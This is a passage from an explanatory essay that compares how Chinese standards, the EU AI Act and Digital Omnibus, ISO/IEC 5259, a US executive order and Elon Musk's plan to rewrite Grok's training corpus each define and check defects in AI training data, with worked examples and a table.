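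Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries after an exhaustive search that ended on 12 January 2026. None came from the major developers, although many of them had released updated models since the form appeared. Developers could not yet be fined then, so the count is little evidence of how they behaved after August. The researchers also drew up a 242-item checklist for judging a summary's quality, with 17 items on the part of the form that includes illegal content. The checklist assesses the summary and not the corpus, so a developer could score well on those items by clearly describing a bad filter.

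EU lawmakers have been stricter about what AI systems produce. The Digital Omnibus bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent if the developer intended this use, or could foresee it and failed to take adequate precautions. It mentions data cleaning, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output as possible precautions, so developers can choose where to intervene, as Longpre and colleagues recommend for toxic text.

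### What the international standard measures

The ISO/IEC 5259 series describes data quality in more technical terms. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published its main parts in 2024 and 2025. Part 1 defines terms, Part 2 lists measures of data quality, and the later parts cover management, processes and governance. Companies adopt the series voluntarily unless a customer or regulator requires it.

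Part 2 begins with general qualities of data, such as accuracy, completeness, consistency and currentness. It adds others that matter especially for machine learning, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Many of the measures are simple ratios. A basic one for accuracy is:

accuracy = number of correct values ÷ number of values checked

The international standard measures the share of labels that are correct, so a corpus with 960 correct labels out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 0.96. The Chinese check, which has a 96% pass mark, measures the share of text free of risks such as discrimination or subversion. A set of insults, each correctly labeled "insult", would therefore score 1.00 on the international measure and 0 on the Chinese one.

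The standard also distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. A value is syntactically accurate if it has an allowed form, and semantically accurate if it has the right meaning. The misspelling "Jndge" fails the first test. A soup recipe labelled "hateful" passes the first test, because "hateful" is an allowed label, but fails the second. The second test is harder to apply to free text because someone has to decide whether the text should match its author's words or the facts.

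None of the quality characteristics in Part 2 is about offensive content. A company could address it under compliance, if a law or contract prohibited such text, or under relevance, if its corpus was for a children's reading tutor. Representativeness would help when a small group writes a third of all posts. Under the standard, companies choose which measures matter and what score is good enough, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the forum comment.

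### Neutrality by executive order

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

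The argument for the order is that some developers had made their models less accurate to make them more inclusive. Its best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. In 2024, Google had apologised for such pictures from its Gemini model. A government that relies on a model for factual work has good reason to reject one that misrepresents history, whatever the developer's motive.

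The main objection is that the order requires neutrality but is not neutral itself. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideological concepts that developers have put into models. Whether and how these exist is partly a factual question, and researchers have published a great deal of evidence on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the order would discourage developers from reducing discriminatory bias. A company that wants federal contracts may also avoid any answer that officials could consider partisan, even an accurate one.

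The order is also in tension with other rules. It describes manipulating how models represent race or sex as part of the problem, so a company that adjusted a chatbot to show more female chief executives, as Google did with its image search, could put a federal contract at risk. Article 10, by contrast, requires the developer of a hiring tool to try to reduce harmful bias.

The order applies to a model's answers and doesn't specify which texts curators should keep. Companies can meet its neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model, and the order generally doesn't require them to disclose sensitive technical details. December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office also relies heavily on documents, along with a way for users to report bad answers. If an agency cancels a contract because a company broke the rules, the company may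 have to pay to remove the model. The order could still affect curators indirectly, since a filter that removes text by or about one group can change a model's answers.

### Musk's plan to delete errors

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, announced on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. His stated reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage.

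This has some merit, since web corpora contain many errors that a capable model could find. Rewriting could also keep useful pages that a filter would discard because of one bad passage.

Critics worried about who would decide what counted as an error. A few days earlier, Musk had called one of Grok's answers about political violence objectively false and said that it repeated the traditional media. He also asked users to suggest "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of rewriting history to fit his own beliefs. Musk's supporters could fairly reply that every filter reflects somebody's beliefs and that a corpus drawn largely from news sites and Wikipedia isn't neutral either, but this doesn't show that one company's corrections would be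 more accurate.

The plan also mixes fixing misprints with changing what authors meant. Correcting the essay's sentence about Tarvish doctors would remove a false claim, but also the evidence that someone believed it. A note saying the claim is false would correct it and keep the evidence.

Even without any political motive, a rewriting model has to be extremely accurate, for the same reason that filters produce so many false positives. Suppose 1% of a million sentences are false. The model corrects 90% of these 10,000 but also changes 2% of the 990,000 true sentences into false ones:

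| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences the model missed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| True sentences the model made false | 0 | 19,800 |
| Total false | 10,000 | 20,800 |

The corrected corpus contains twice as many false sentences as the original. The number would not rise if the model introduced errors into no more than about 0.9% of the true sentences. The new errors would also be harder to find, because they would all come from the same model, whereas mistakes by millions of authors often contradict one another.

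### The same sentence under different rules

The instruments differ as much in who makes the decision as in what they count as a defect:

| Instrument | What counts as a defect | Who decides | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654 and 45652 | Illegal or unhealthy content, with inaccurate labels handled separately | The state lists the risks and companies apply them | Source limits, samples and pass rates |
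| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | Errors and gaps, with harmful bias examined separately | The developer, subject to the authorities | Assessment before sale and official supervision |
| EU training summary | Illegal content | Legislators and courts define it and developers choose the filters | The AI Office reviews the form |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Failure to meet chosen quality targets | The company using the standard | Measurements and voluntary audits |
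| US order | Untruthful or ideologically slanted answers | Federal agencies | Documents, user reports and contract terms |
| Musk's plan | Whatever the rewriting model treats as false or missing | xAI | No outside check announced |

The essay's sentence about Tarvish doctors would count as ethnic discrimination in China. Under Article 10 it is an accurate record, but a developer who trained a doctor-hiring tool on it would have to address the bias. The sentence probably isn't illegal hate speech, and it would pass an accuracy check against the printed essay. The American order would apply only when a model answered a question about the Tarvish, and a truthful answer would contradict the claim. Musk's plan would presumably correct or delete the sentence.

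The court judgment should pass under all of these rules because it truthfully reports what the defendant shouted. It is most likely to fail a Chinese company's keyword search, which could put it among the 2% of documents allowed to fail.
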